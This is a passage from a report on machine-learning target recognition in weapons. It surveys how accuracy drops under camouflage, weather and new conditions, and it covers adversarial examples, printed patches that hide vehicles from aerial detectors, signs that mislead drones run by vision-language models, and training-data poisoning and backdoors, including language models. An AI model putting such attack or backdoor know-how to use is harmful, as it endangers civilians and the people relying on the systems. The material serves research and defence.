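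Camouflage deliberately changes a vehicle's appearance, which can make a detector less accurate. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle, then tested it on seven of those types. Its mean average precision (mAP) was 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on vehicles under branches, nets or special sheeting. Most of the photographs were close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle was easy to see, so the difficulty was in telling similar types apart. They did not train a comparison detector on real camouflaged vehicles, so they could not determine how much of the 30-point drop came from the unfamiliar appearance and how much from parts of the vehicle being hidden.

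Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues tested publicly available detectors on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026). The frames show people, tanks, other army vehicles and civilian cars, some of them in snow or partly behind trees. The models only had to distinguish people from vehicles, yet the best scored 29.3 out of 100 on a lenient version of mean average precision (mAP), a standard measure of detection accuracy. The team concluded that training on military images is still crucial.

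That conclusion is plausible, but the study did not train any model on such images, so it could not measure how much the training would help. Many of the objects were tiny, and all the models did badly on small objects seen from the air. The metric was also strict in some cases. The correct box around a tank included its gun barrel, so a detector that found the tank but left out the barrel could lose credit.

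### Snow, fog and winter trees

Air defences increasingly have to find small drones. In *Beyond Clear Skies*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) used a game engine to produce pairs of images with the same drone, street and camera position, one in clear weather and one in bad weather, so the drones were no farther away in the snowy images than in the clear ones. The detectors had trained on clear-weather simulations and real photographs. Snow raised the share of drones they missed by 15.8 percentage points and fog raised it by 12.7, but false alarms barely increased as a share of all detections.

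The same loss of accuracy can have quite different consequences for different weapons. Missed drones are the more dangerous error for a gun that protects a base, but a munition that attacks vehicles usually puts civilians at greater risk through false alarms than through missed targets. A single score such as mean average precision (mAP) does not show which kind of error increased.

In real recordings of one site, a detector built for urban scenes missed 31 per cent of drones in summer but only 21 per cent in winter, even though most of its training images were simulations without winter scenes. Bare trees may have made the drones easier to see. Researchers who test only on artificially snowy images would miss that a change of season can also make a task easier.

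### Larger and more varied training data

Training on more varied data can recover some of the lost accuracy. OpenAI trained CLIP, released in 2021, on 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP and an older network, ResNet-101, both scored 76.2 per cent on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On Recht's rebuilt test set, CLIP scored 70.1 per cent and ResNet-101 scored 64.3. On sketches of the same kinds of object, the scores were 60.2 and 25.2 per cent. These results were strong evidence that neural networks differ in how much accuracy they lose when conditions change.

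*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022) attributed CLIP's advantage on unfamiliar images mainly to the variety of its training images rather than to its use of language. Those images came from the internet, which contains many sketches, so sketches are more familiar to CLIP than to a network trained only on photographs. Large collections narrow the gap partly by including more of the conditions a model might meet. They help less with things that people rarely put online, such as radar images of an enemy's newest vehicle.

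The results closer to military use fit this explanation. Van Woerden and colleagues (2025) tested versions of CLIP on 18 types of military vehicle with parts of each image covered. When the team trained only a final layer on top of CLIP, accuracy dropped sharply once about 35 per cent of the image was covered. When they also retrained the rest of the network on military vehicles, accuracy dropped sharply only beyond 60 per cent. In the tests by Liezenga and colleagues, larger models generally did better, but YOLO-World, which uses CLIP's text component to search for objects by name, scored 27.1, slightly below the best model. The team considered more general vision-language models an underexplored direction for future work.

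The size of a model or its training set is, by itself, a poor predictor of how well the model handles new conditions. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, which had been pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. In new scenes it identified 16.8 per cent of vehicles, fewer than the network pretrained on ordinary photographs. When the vehicles were blanked out of familiar scenes, it did better than that network, apparently because it had become better at recognising the ground. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for finding landmines on the surface, all the detectors lost accuracy under changed conditions. The smallest drop was from 88.0 to 79.9 on the lenient version of mAP, and a detector's design seemed to matter more than its number of weights.

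Developers can also create some of the variety that their training data lacks. Stein and colleagues used image-editing software to paint camouflage onto their training photographs, which raised the detector's score on real camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9. Just covering parts of the photographs with black bars raised it to 62.6. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, generated artificial aerial images of a new region. Their detectors beat ones trained only on the original region by 4 to 23 per cent, and beat ready-made detectors that can search for any named object by more than 50 per cent.

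These gains depend on knowing roughly what will change. Stein's team knew that the test vehicles would be under nets and branches. The editing software reproduced special camouflage sheeting badly, and synthetic images from its unadapted version lowered the detector's score for that sheeting from 75.4 to 70.9. The images helped only after the team showed the software real examples.

A detector's score can improve without the detector finding more targets. Lenhard and colleagues added simulated weather to the training of seven detectors and raised their scores on a set of distant drones by 12.7 points on average. The detectors still missed nearly half of the drones, about as many as before. Most of the improvement came from better-placed bounding boxes and more accurate confidence scores.

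### Detecting unfamiliar images

A model that cannot classify an unfamiliar image might still detect that it is unfamiliar, so that the weapon does not fire. The simplest method is to reject any image for which the model's highest confidence score is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) found that this works better than chance, because networks tend to give lower scores to unfamiliar images. But a network can also give a high score to an object that fits none of its labels.

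Before a network scores an image, it converts the image into a list of numbers that summarise the patterns it has found. Developers can record these lists for the training images and have the software reject any new image whose list is far from all of them. They can also train several networks from different starting weights and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Ovadia and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found that such groups gave more trustworthy confidence scores than the other methods they tested. The scores from every method they tested became less trustworthy as the images differed more from the training data, which is when an operator would most need them.

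*Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025) provides simulated aerial images in six kinds of weather to help researchers test such error detectors. For real use, developers also have to decide how sensitive to make the detectors. If snow covers the whole search area, a sensitive detector may reject every image, and the munition will fly home or destroy itself without attacking. That is safe for civilians but makes the weapon useless in winter. For an air-defence gun, holding fire may be the worse error.

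A network can be worse at identifying a vehicle from a new angle if it was trained on other vehicles from that angle. In one of Shaya's experiments, the network was trained on images of most vehicle types at the test angle, but of a few types only at an angle 45 degrees away. It identified those few correctly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent when its training images showed no vehicles at the test angle. It usually mistook them for types it had been trained on at that angle. An army might have radar images of enemy tanks from every angle but only a few images of local tractors, and its classifier might then mistake a tractor for a tank.

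None of these methods can detect a change in meaning, because a lorry that an army has requisitioned looks just as familiar as before.

### Comparison with rules and older methods

None of these studies tested hand-written rules on the same images, so they do not show that such rules would have done better. There is some evidence that older recognition methods share the weakness. According to Shaya, Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005, before deep networks dominated the field, that several methods scored well on MSTAR because of the matching backgrounds. Many methods of that period compared images with stored examples, so they were not purely hand-written rules either.

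*ATRNet-STAR* allows a partial comparison of models with and without built-in human knowledge. One of its ten models, LDSF, combines learning with a physics-based description of how the parts of a vehicle reflect radar waves. In the woodland scene, LDSF identified 26.3 per cent of vehicles. Eight of the other models had neither such a description nor an extra task of separating vehicle from background. Seven of these identified between 2 and 7 per cent, and the eighth, which also used the phase of the radar waves, identified about 20 per cent. LDSF uses phase too, so the description probably accounts for only part of its advantage. When the frequency band changed instead, LDSF did worse than the best network, scoring 60.9 per cent against 89.2.

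The system with the smaller drop in accuracy is not always the better choice. Suppose a rule-based recogniser identifies 30 per cent of vehicles in summer and 28 per cent in winter, while a learned model identifies 90 per cent in summer and 50 per cent in winter. The rules are more robust, as Jensen and colleagues use the word, but the learned model still identifies more vehicles in winter. The rules would be the better choice only if their errors did less harm or were easier to foresee. Rules that use only a few physical measurements, like those of the ship's gun, do better when the scenery changes.

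### What public tests leave out

These experiments do not measure the failure rate of any weapon in service. *ATRNet-STAR* contains only civilian vehicles, and Stein's team had 24 training photographs of each type. A large military power may have far more training data. Its weapons may also combine radar with infrared, follow an object for several seconds instead of judging one image, and attack only above a high confidence threshold. These differences could make them more reliable than the public models. In several of the studies, the researchers also wanted to demonstrate a remedy for lost accuracy, so they had reason to choose conditions in which accuracy falls a lot.

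Real conditions could also be harder than the public tests. Every vehicle in the radar benchmarks belongs to one of the listed types, and each image contains a vehicle that someone has located. A weapon has to search landscapes with many objects that its developers never listed, while the enemy tries to hide.

Armed forces could reduce this uncertainty without publishing their images. The European consortium behind the French and Norwegian videos kept the videos private but allowed its researchers to publish the models' scores. A government could likewise report how much a weapon's accuracy falls in new conditions, although it would hesitate to tell its enemies which conditions those are.

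## Experiments on deliberately deceiving and corrupting models

Changes in weather, angle or terrain lower a model's accuracy by accident, but an enemy can do more damage by searching for a change that causes an error or by tampering with the training data. Ordinary tests are poor at measuring either risk. The 3/*n* rule gives a likely upper limit on a weapon's failure rate for images drawn at random from one setting, whereas an enemy chooses images deliberately. A classifier that errs on one image in a million can still err every time if the enemy knows how to produce that image.

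### How small changes add up

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues made image classifiers mislabel photographs by altering the images too slightly for people to notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explained the effect with simple arithmetic.

In the simplest learned model, the score is a weighted sum of the *n* inputs. An attacker who can change each input by at most *e* raises every input with a positive weight by *e* and lowers every input with a negative weight by *e*, so that every change increases the score. If the average size of a weight is *m*, the score rises by *e* × *n* × *m*. For an image of 10,000 pixels, with *e* = 0.01 and *m* = 0.01, the score rises by 1, although no pixel changes by more than 1 per cent of the range from black to white.

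A change of 1 in a raw score can decide whether a munition attacks. In the earlier example, raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 gave "launcher" a confidence score of 0.94, above the threshold of 0.90. If the raw score for "launcher" falls to 3, the confidence score drops to 0.84 and the munition does not dive. Raising a harmless vehicle's raw score for "launcher" from 3 to 4 would lift the confidence score from 0.84 to 0.94, enough for the munition to dive.

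Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same size, random changes typically move the score by *e* × √*n* × *m*, which is 0.01 here, a hundredth of the shift that aimed changes produce. Testers who add random sensor noise to their images will therefore miss the problem. The problem is worse for larger images. Even if developers shrink the weights in proportion to 1/√*n* to keep scores in a normal range, the shift from aimed changes grows with √*n* and would be about 17 for a colour photograph of three million numbers.

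Goodfellow and colleagues altered images to make machine learning models misclassify them. A simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6 per cent, which rose to 99 per cent when they shifted each pixel by a quarter of its range. People could still read the altered digits easily. A small neural network got 89.4 per cent of digits altered in this way wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. A much larger network mislabelled a photograph after changes no bigger than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

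Real networks are not linear, so the arithmetic is at best an approximation for them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks bend more often between an image and its altered version than in random directions, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear argument. The same year, Ilyas and colleagues argued instead that networks learn faint patterns that people cannot see but that do help predict the label, and that attackers alter those patterns. Researchers agree that altered images can fool networks but still dispute the cause.

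The gun described earlier has only three inputs, so small changes cannot add up in this way. Increasing each by 1 per cent raises a helicopter's speed from 60 metres per second to 60.6, far below the threshold of 200. But hand-written software that added up thousands of pixel values would have much the same weakness as the linear model.

### What the attacker knows and can reach

With full access to a model, an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the model's output score. An attacker who can only submit images and see the answers has to find a change that causes an error by trial and error, which takes many attempts. Making that many attempts is realistic against an online service but hardly against a munition in flight, unless the attacker has captured one or can buy the same product.

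Enemies without either kind of access can train a substitute model for the same task and find input changes that fool it. These changes often fool the real target too. Papernot and colleagues (2017) used a substitute to attack a commercial image classifier whose workings they could not see, and it misclassified 84 per cent of their altered images. However, patterns made for one version of a detector have sometimes worked poorly on the next.

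Armies make their models easier to deceive if they build them from public ones. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, point out that anyone can download a public model and study its weaknesses. Retraining it on military images changes only a small part of the network, so they expect the weaknesses to remain. A model developed in secret from the start would be harder to study but would cost more. They also recommend fielding several different models, because if every weapon uses the single best one, an enemy who captures one weapon learns how to deceive all of them.

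Attacks also differ in the access they require. A digital attack alters the image file, which in war would usually mean breaking into the weapon's computer. A physical attack alters something in front of the camera, such as the paint on a vehicle. *Adversarial camera stickers (2019)* describes a third approach, placing a translucent sticker on the camera's lens. Poisoning requires access to the training data but not to the finished weapon.

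### Turtles and stop signs

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that a printed pattern will usually fail to deceive a detector once printing, lighting and camera movement have changed how it looks. They printed altered photographs of stop signs on office paper and photographed them again from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to seeing a full-size sign from a few metres. With one attack method, a detector found the altered signs 45 per cent as often as unaltered ones at 0.5 metres but 96 per cent as often at 1.5 metres, so a car approaching a sign would misread it only briefly.

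The evidence was weaker than the title suggests. At 1.5 metres the detector found only 28 per cent of the unaltered signs, which left few detections for an attack to prevent. One attack on a different model became more effective with distance, probably because its pattern was coarser. Lu and colleagues also left open whether a pattern could work from most viewpoints.

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues made physical objects designed to fool an image classifier from many viewpoints. They simulated views of an object at different distances and angles, with varied lighting and camera noise, and chose the surface colours that worked best on average rather than for one image. They then 3D-printed a turtle in these colours and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. A standard classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another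 wrong object in 16 and a turtle in 2. It recognised a turtle printed in ordinary colours almost every time. A baseball made in the same way was classified as "espresso" in 59 photographs and as a baseball in 10. The team had full access to the classifier, and found that patterns generally have to be more visible to work across a wider range of views.

Road signs are a harder case because the attacker has to modify a real object. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers that looked like graffiti on a stop sign. Their classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car. Again the team had full access to the classifier, which received pictures already cropped to the sign and so, unlike a detector, did not have to find the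 sign first. Lu and colleagues replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), and Eykholt's team then extended its method to a detector.

A success rate per frame can overstate the danger to a system that watches an object for several seconds. Suppose a pattern hides a vehicle in 85 per cent of frames. If the frames were independent, the vehicle would have only a 4 per cent chance of staying hidden through 20 of them. The true figure would be higher, because consecutive frames look much alike. *Weighted Average Precision (2020)*, a study of self-driving cars, found that tracking objects from frame to frame makes attacks harder but does not stop carefully made ones. Hiding a vehicle is also harder in this respect than provoking a false attack, because the pattern has to work throughout the weapon's search. A badly designed munition might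 attack a bus after a single high score.

### Patches seen from the air

Most of the experiments closest to targeting use a patch, a printed pattern that covers part of an object. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, from TNO, the Dutch defence ministry and universities, pasted patches onto aircraft in aerial photographs. They compared each patch with one of random noise of the same size, because covering part of an aircraft makes it harder to detect whatever the pattern. The detector's average precision without a patch is 100 per cent by definition, because the team counted its results on the original images as correct.

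| Patch | Share of the box around the aircraft | Average precision with random noise | Average precision with the optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 4% | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small, on the aircraft | 1% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 4% | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The small patch is the most striking result because its pattern alone accounts for a drop of 56 points. A less colourful version had much less effect. The team never printed the patches. It envisaged a system that filters drone footage and passes only the detected objects to an analyst. If the software misses an aircraft, the analyst never sees it and so cannot notice the odd square on its wing.

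*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes tests of printed patches designed to hide cars from a detector. The researchers put poster-sized sheets on car roofs, or long strips on the ground around the cars, then filmed from a building at a height of 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres. The detector's score for the presence of an object fell by between 25 and 80 per cent on average, depending on the car, the light and the position of the patch. For a white car parked in the sun, a roof patch lowered the score by 71 per cent in the street but by only 25 per cent in a car park. The strips worked better than the roof patches in digital tests but worse when printed. The team had full access to the detector and had optimised the patches on hundreds of photographs of the same two places, an advantage that an army on the move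 would seldom have.

Simulated snow, rain and fog weakened these patches only modestly. The average reduction in the detector's score from a digital roof patch in the street shrank from 71 to 62 per cent. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports that, in digital tests on the same street, simulated weather alone cut the detector's mean average precision from 56.2 to 34.2 per cent. With a roof patch, it was 6.0 per cent in clear conditions and 7.1 per cent in bad weather. A random pattern in the same position cut it to 20.0 per cent in clear conditions, so most of the drop there came from covering the roof. The paper's figures for printed patches are those Du and colleagues published five years earlier, so it adds no new evidence from outdoors.

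A stronger objection is that distance blurs the patch. A sheet 1.2 metres long spans about 60 pixels if each pixel shows 2 centimetres of ground, but only 6 if each shows 20, which is too few to reproduce a detailed pattern. But a camera that far away also records less of the vehicle, and a munition that dives will eventually come close. These outdoor experiments show that the attack can work at 40 to 60 metres under favourable conditions. They do not show how often it would work against a weapon whose software the attacker has never seen.

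### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

A model that performs very well on average may still have a weakness that an opponent can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. The program was trained with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo and won more than 97 per cent of their games, yet it lost to amateurs. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a danger that KataGo did not detect until too late. One of the researchers learned the method and used it to beat strong Go programs without a computer's help.

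KataGo's developers added such positions to its training. In a 2024 follow-up study, members of the same group tested that defence and two others, and newly trained opponents beat all three. Go is a useful test because nothing is hidden, the rules never change and KataGo had played many millions of games against itself. A targeting model has none of these advantages. However, the attackers could play against KataGo as often as they liked, and no army will give an enemy that kind of access to its weapons.

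### Written words and several sensors

Vision-language models, which process images and text together, can be misled by writing in the scene. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2021 that CLIP labelled an apple an iPod after someone stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" on it. This attack needs no mathematics and no access to the model's weights, and it worked even though earlier experiments had found CLIP comparatively robust to unfamiliar images.

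Systems that act on such models' output are also vulnerable. *CHAI* (Burbano et al., 2025) optimised the wording and appearance of signs placed in view of drones and vehicles controlled by large vision-language models. The signs worked in up to 95.5 per cent of trials in which a drone had to follow a particular vehicle, 81.8 per cent of driving trials and 68.1 per cent of trials in which a drone had to choose a safe place to land. A small classifier that can only output "launcher", "lorry" or "tractor" does not follow instructions on signs. An army that replaced it with a more general model to cope better with new conditions, such as snow, might therefore make the system vulnerable to this attack.

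In experiments so far, again with self-driving cars, combining sensors has often failed to prevent deception, even though a printed pattern that changes a camera image does not affect a radar echo. Cao and colleagues (2021) designed 3D-printed objects whose shape affected both a camera and a laser scanner, and more than 90 per cent of their attacks on the combined system succeeded. Cheng and colleagues (2024) attacked only the camera in systems that merged both sensors, and reduced mean average precision in one of them from 82 to 35 per cent. The network in such a system learns how much weight to give each sensor, and may learn to rely mainly on the camera. A written rule that both sensors must independently identify a target before the weapon fires would prevent an attack on a false target when only the camera was deceived, but an enemy could then hide a vehicle by deceiving either sensor.

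### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can add examples to the training data can plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed this in 2017 by adding pictures of stop signs with a small sticker to a training set and labelling them as speed limits. The network read ordinary signs correctly but misread more than 90 per cent of stop signs with the sticker as speed limits. When the team retrained it to read Swedish signs, its accuracy still fell by 25 per cent on average if the sticker was present. Developers who adapt somebody else's model can therefore inherit a backdoor without knowing it.

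Experiments published in October 2025 by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 documents were enough to corrupt language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The documents, mixed into the training data, taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the documents made up 0.00016 per cent of its training text. These results contradict the assumption, held by many researchers until recently, that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make very large datasets safer.

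Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and nobody has shown that the same number of poisoned examples would plant a subtler one, or that the finding applies to networks that recognise vehicles. But the result means that a large training set can't be assumed to protect a model. Data collection is often the weak point. Carlini and colleagues (2023) calculated that they could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the images in a large public collection by buying 60 dollars' worth of expired web addresses.

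Armed forces can guard their own photographs, but many of those photographs show an enemy's vehicles. An enemy that expects its vehicles to appear in the next training set could mark them distinctively, then remove the marks when fighting starts. Testing will not reveal this if the test photographs show the same marks. A backdoor with a secret trigger is even harder to find, because the model could pass three thousand trials without a failure if none of them included the trigger.

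### Defences and how they have fared

The most successful defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model while they train it. They look for weights that keep the average error small even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image:

minimise over the weights: average over images of [ maximum over changes of at most *e* of the error ]

Goodfellow and colleagues' early version of adversarial training cut their network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training with random noise instead left the error rate between 86 and 90 per cent, as expected from the arithmetic. But they trained against an attack that altered each image in a single step, and later attacks that used many small steps defeated networks trained this way. Researchers now train against the stronger attacks, which takes much more computation.

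The public leaderboard RobustBench tracks progress. Its best-known test uses small photographs in ten categories and lets the attacker change each colour value by about 3 per cent. In 2024, a method called MeanSparse raised the record to 75.3 per cent of images classified correctly under attack. The same kind of model classifies about 94 per cent correctly without an attack. On ImageNet, with half the permitted change, MeanSparse reached 62.1 per cent. Bartoldson and colleagues, who held the previous record, estimated that people would score about 90 per cent on the small photographs under attack, because some of the changes make an object look like something else. A decade of work has therefore closed much of the gap, but only for one narrowly defined kind of change. The scores do not cover patches, which alter a few pixels by any amount.

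Another approach gives a mathematical guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) classified many noisy copies of each image and took the most common label. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, no change below a certain total size can alter the result, except with a small, known probability. They certified 49 per cent of ImageNet photographs against changes smaller than 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Turning a single pixel from black to white exceeds that limit, at about 1.7. Xiang and colleagues (2022) designed a method for patches and certified 62.1 per cent of ImageNet photographs against any square patch covering 2 per cent of the image. Adding a patch is closer to what an enemy might do to a vehicle, but a guarantee for a classifier does not automatically apply to a detector that must find small objects in a landscape.

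Defenders can also look for the attack itself. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, made 24 patches to hide cars, vans, buses and lorries in drone images. On a scale from 0 to 1, they lowered a vehicle detector's average score from 0.55 to 0.38. A second detector that he trained to find patches scored 0.68, so on average the patches were easier to find than the vehicles had been without them. Larger, more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were also more conspicuous. An enemy who knew about the patch detector would use grey patches, since it scored only 0.12 and 0.13 on two greyscale ones, probably because he had trained it mostly on colourful patches.

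Researchers have repeatedly broken published defences for machine-learning models. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven worked only by making it hard to calculate which changes to an input would do harm. They broke six of these completely and one partly. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve defences for language models and broke most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although the inventors of most had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The inventors had generally tested against existing attacks, whereas the later teams designed attacks for each defence. To avoid this mistake, *ARMOR (2026)*, on a training method for aerial detectors, calls for tests against patches made without knowledge of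 the defence, as the most practical threat, and patches made to defeat it, as the hardest.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for some of this work. Its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which ended in 2024, sought general defences and produced public software for testing them. Its successor, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), began in 2025 and aims to build a team that attacks AI-enabled military systems with physical, electronic and cyber methods to find their weaknesses before an enemy does. This shift is consistent with the record of broken defences. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues wrote that the vulnerability had no known solution and that learned systems were not mature enough to run high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations without human control. The scores have improved since then, but nobody has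 found a general solution.

### Comparison with decoys, flares and jamming

The Asser Institute's *Is wearing sunglasses an attack?* (2024) states that all weapons have countermeasures, and armies were deceiving weapons long before anyone trained a neural network. Aircraft drop strips of foil to fill a radar screen with false echoes and release flares to draw off heat-seeking missiles. Jammers drown a radio signal in noise. An inflatable tank deceives human observers and will probably deceive a camera classifier for the same reason, so using a learned model does not make the older methods obsolete.

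Anyone who knows that a missile steers towards the hottest object can deceive it with a flare, without having seen its software. The attacks using the turtle, the stop sign and the aerial patches, by contrast, all depended on full access to the model. In this respect, an army that keeps its model secret may be harder to deceive than one whose missiles follow a simple rule.

It takes a smaller change to deceive a learned model than a weapon that follows a fixed rule. A flare has to give off real heat and a decoy has to return a real echo, because the rule measures those quantities, and each further quantity the weapon checks makes the decoy more expensive. A patch covering 1 per cent of the box around an aircraft can deceive a learned model without resembling anything in particular. Officers who look at the scene may not recognise the patch as a countermeasure, and have no obvious way to estimate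 what else would have the same effect.

The two systems also differ in how they can be repaired. If a missile chases flares, engineers can see which condition failed and add another, such as requiring the object to move like an aircraft. The enemy then has to build a flare that moves that way. Engineers can retrain a classifier that misses an aircraft with a patch on it by using examples of that patch, but the Go experiments suggest that an opponent will find another pattern, and nobody can list the ones that remain.

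Poisoning a model is roughly equivalent to a disloyal programmer inserting a hidden command in written software. A reviewer has some chance of finding that command, but a backdoor in a network is spread over its weights. Outsiders may also have put it there without access to the developer's computers.

The experiments therefore only partly support the claim that learned models are easier to deceive. Learned models fail after smaller and stranger changes to their input than rules based on a few physical measurements do, and attackers can also corrupt their training data. But exploiting either weakness usually takes more knowledge and preparation than releasing a flare. No study has measured how hard it is to deceive a learned weapon compared with a rule-based one that does the same job.

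### Who is responsible for a deceived weapon

Additional Protocol I permits ruses of war, such as camouflage and decoys, and a patch that hides a tank seems to qualify. But the deceived weapon may strike something else. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), Jonathan Kwik considers which side then has an attacker's obligations, including the duty to take precautions. The army that launched the weapon is the obvious candidate, but the other side's countermeasure may have determined where it landed. Kwik proposes that responsibility should pass to whoever made the countermeasure when the harm was foreseeable.

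Two invented cases show how this might work. If soldiers paint a pattern on a civilian bus so that enemy munitions misidentify it as a rocket launcher, they can foresee the result, and on Kwik's approach they have in effect chosen the target. If they paint their own launcher so that munitions fail to detect it, and one hits a farm lorry instead, they may not have foreseen it. The test is hard to apply here because learned models are opaque, and the soldiers who made the pattern probably know even less than the weapon's owners about what the model will select instead.

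*When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?*, a response by Boothby, a former senior legal officer of the Royal Air Force, describes a hypothetical case in which one state's AI selects a target and another state's automatic defence interferes, causing the weapon to attack civilians. Boothby asks whether international criminal law could sensibly apply, even if the relevant evidence were available. That evidence would be hard to obtain, because investigators would need the model, the image it received and a record of the interference.

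The protocol also prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing enemies by inviting their confidence that the law protects someone, and then betraying that confidence. Opening fire from a tank painted with a red cross is a clear case. It is less clear whether the rule covers a tank with an abstract pattern that makes a network label it "ambulance". Any person would still see a tank, and it is unclear whether software can have the confidence that the rule requires. According to the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare*, few writers have examined how such countermeasures interact with perfidy or with precautions in attack.

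Under Kwik's test, the side that launches the weapon also has duties. Researchers have published attacks on image classifiers since 2013, so a commander can foresee that an enemy might try one. A commander who sends such a weapon where it is likely to strike civilians if its model is deceived would struggle to argue that the enemy alone was responsible.

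## Experiments on explanations and on the people who rely on them

If developers knew which features of an image their classifier relied on, they could discover before an army fielded it that it was recognising tanks by the ground around them. Researchers have tried to find this out by mapping the image regions that influenced an output, by building models designed to be understandable, and by analysing the numbers inside a trained network. Whether any of these methods makes a weapon safer also depends on what people do with the explanations.

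### Maps of influential pixels

The simplest map uses the same calculation as an attacker with full access to a model. For each pixel, the software works out how fast the score for "launcher" would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. This rate is the gradient. Suppose brightening a pixel on the launch tube by 0.01 raises the raw score by 0.002, while the same change to a pixel of sky raises it by 0.00001. The gradients are 0.2 and 0.001, so the tube pixel is bright on the map and the sky pixel is dark.

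Plain gradient maps look grainy, so researchers have devised many refinements. Guided backpropagation works backwards through the network's layers, setting negative values to zero, and produces crisp outlines. GradCAM measures influence at a late layer and produces a coarse patch of colour over the relevant area. Developers often chose between these methods by judging whether the maps looked sensible.

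*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed why that is risky. The team replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map of its reasons ought to change. The gradient and GradCAM maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, and from a method that combines it with GradCAM, stayed almost the same however many layers the team randomised.

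In another test, the team shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the wrong answers. The networks reproduced more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels but could only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape explained the answer.

The maps that failed resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any model or training data. An officer who saw a crisp outline of a rocket launcher might conclude that the network had recognised the launcher, even though a network with random weights would have produced nearly the same picture.

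Later work qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task and the images. When tested on pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and its maps looked different from those of a random network, so it passed the sanity check. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to randomised weights.

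Passing all of these tests shows that a method's maps depend on the model, but not that the maps are correct. Nobody knows what the correct map for a real network would look like. An army could at least run the tests on its own software. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies them to detectors, which are closer to a targeting model than classifiers are.

Even a correct map shows only where the influential pixels are. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gives the example of a photograph of a husky. The map explaining the label "Siberian husky" looks much the same as the map explaining "transverse flute". In the radar experiments described earlier, a map that highlighted the ground around the vehicle would have exposed the fault. A map would help less with a fault that has no location, such as a slight blur across every photograph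 of one vehicle type. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in training images and found that maps did little to help users discover a shortcut they did not already suspect, especially an invisible one.

### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argued against adding explanations to a model after it is built. An explanation that matches the model on every input could replace the model. One that matches it on 90 per cent of inputs is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and the user cannot tell which those are. She concluded that, for serious decisions, developers should use models simple enough for people to understand.

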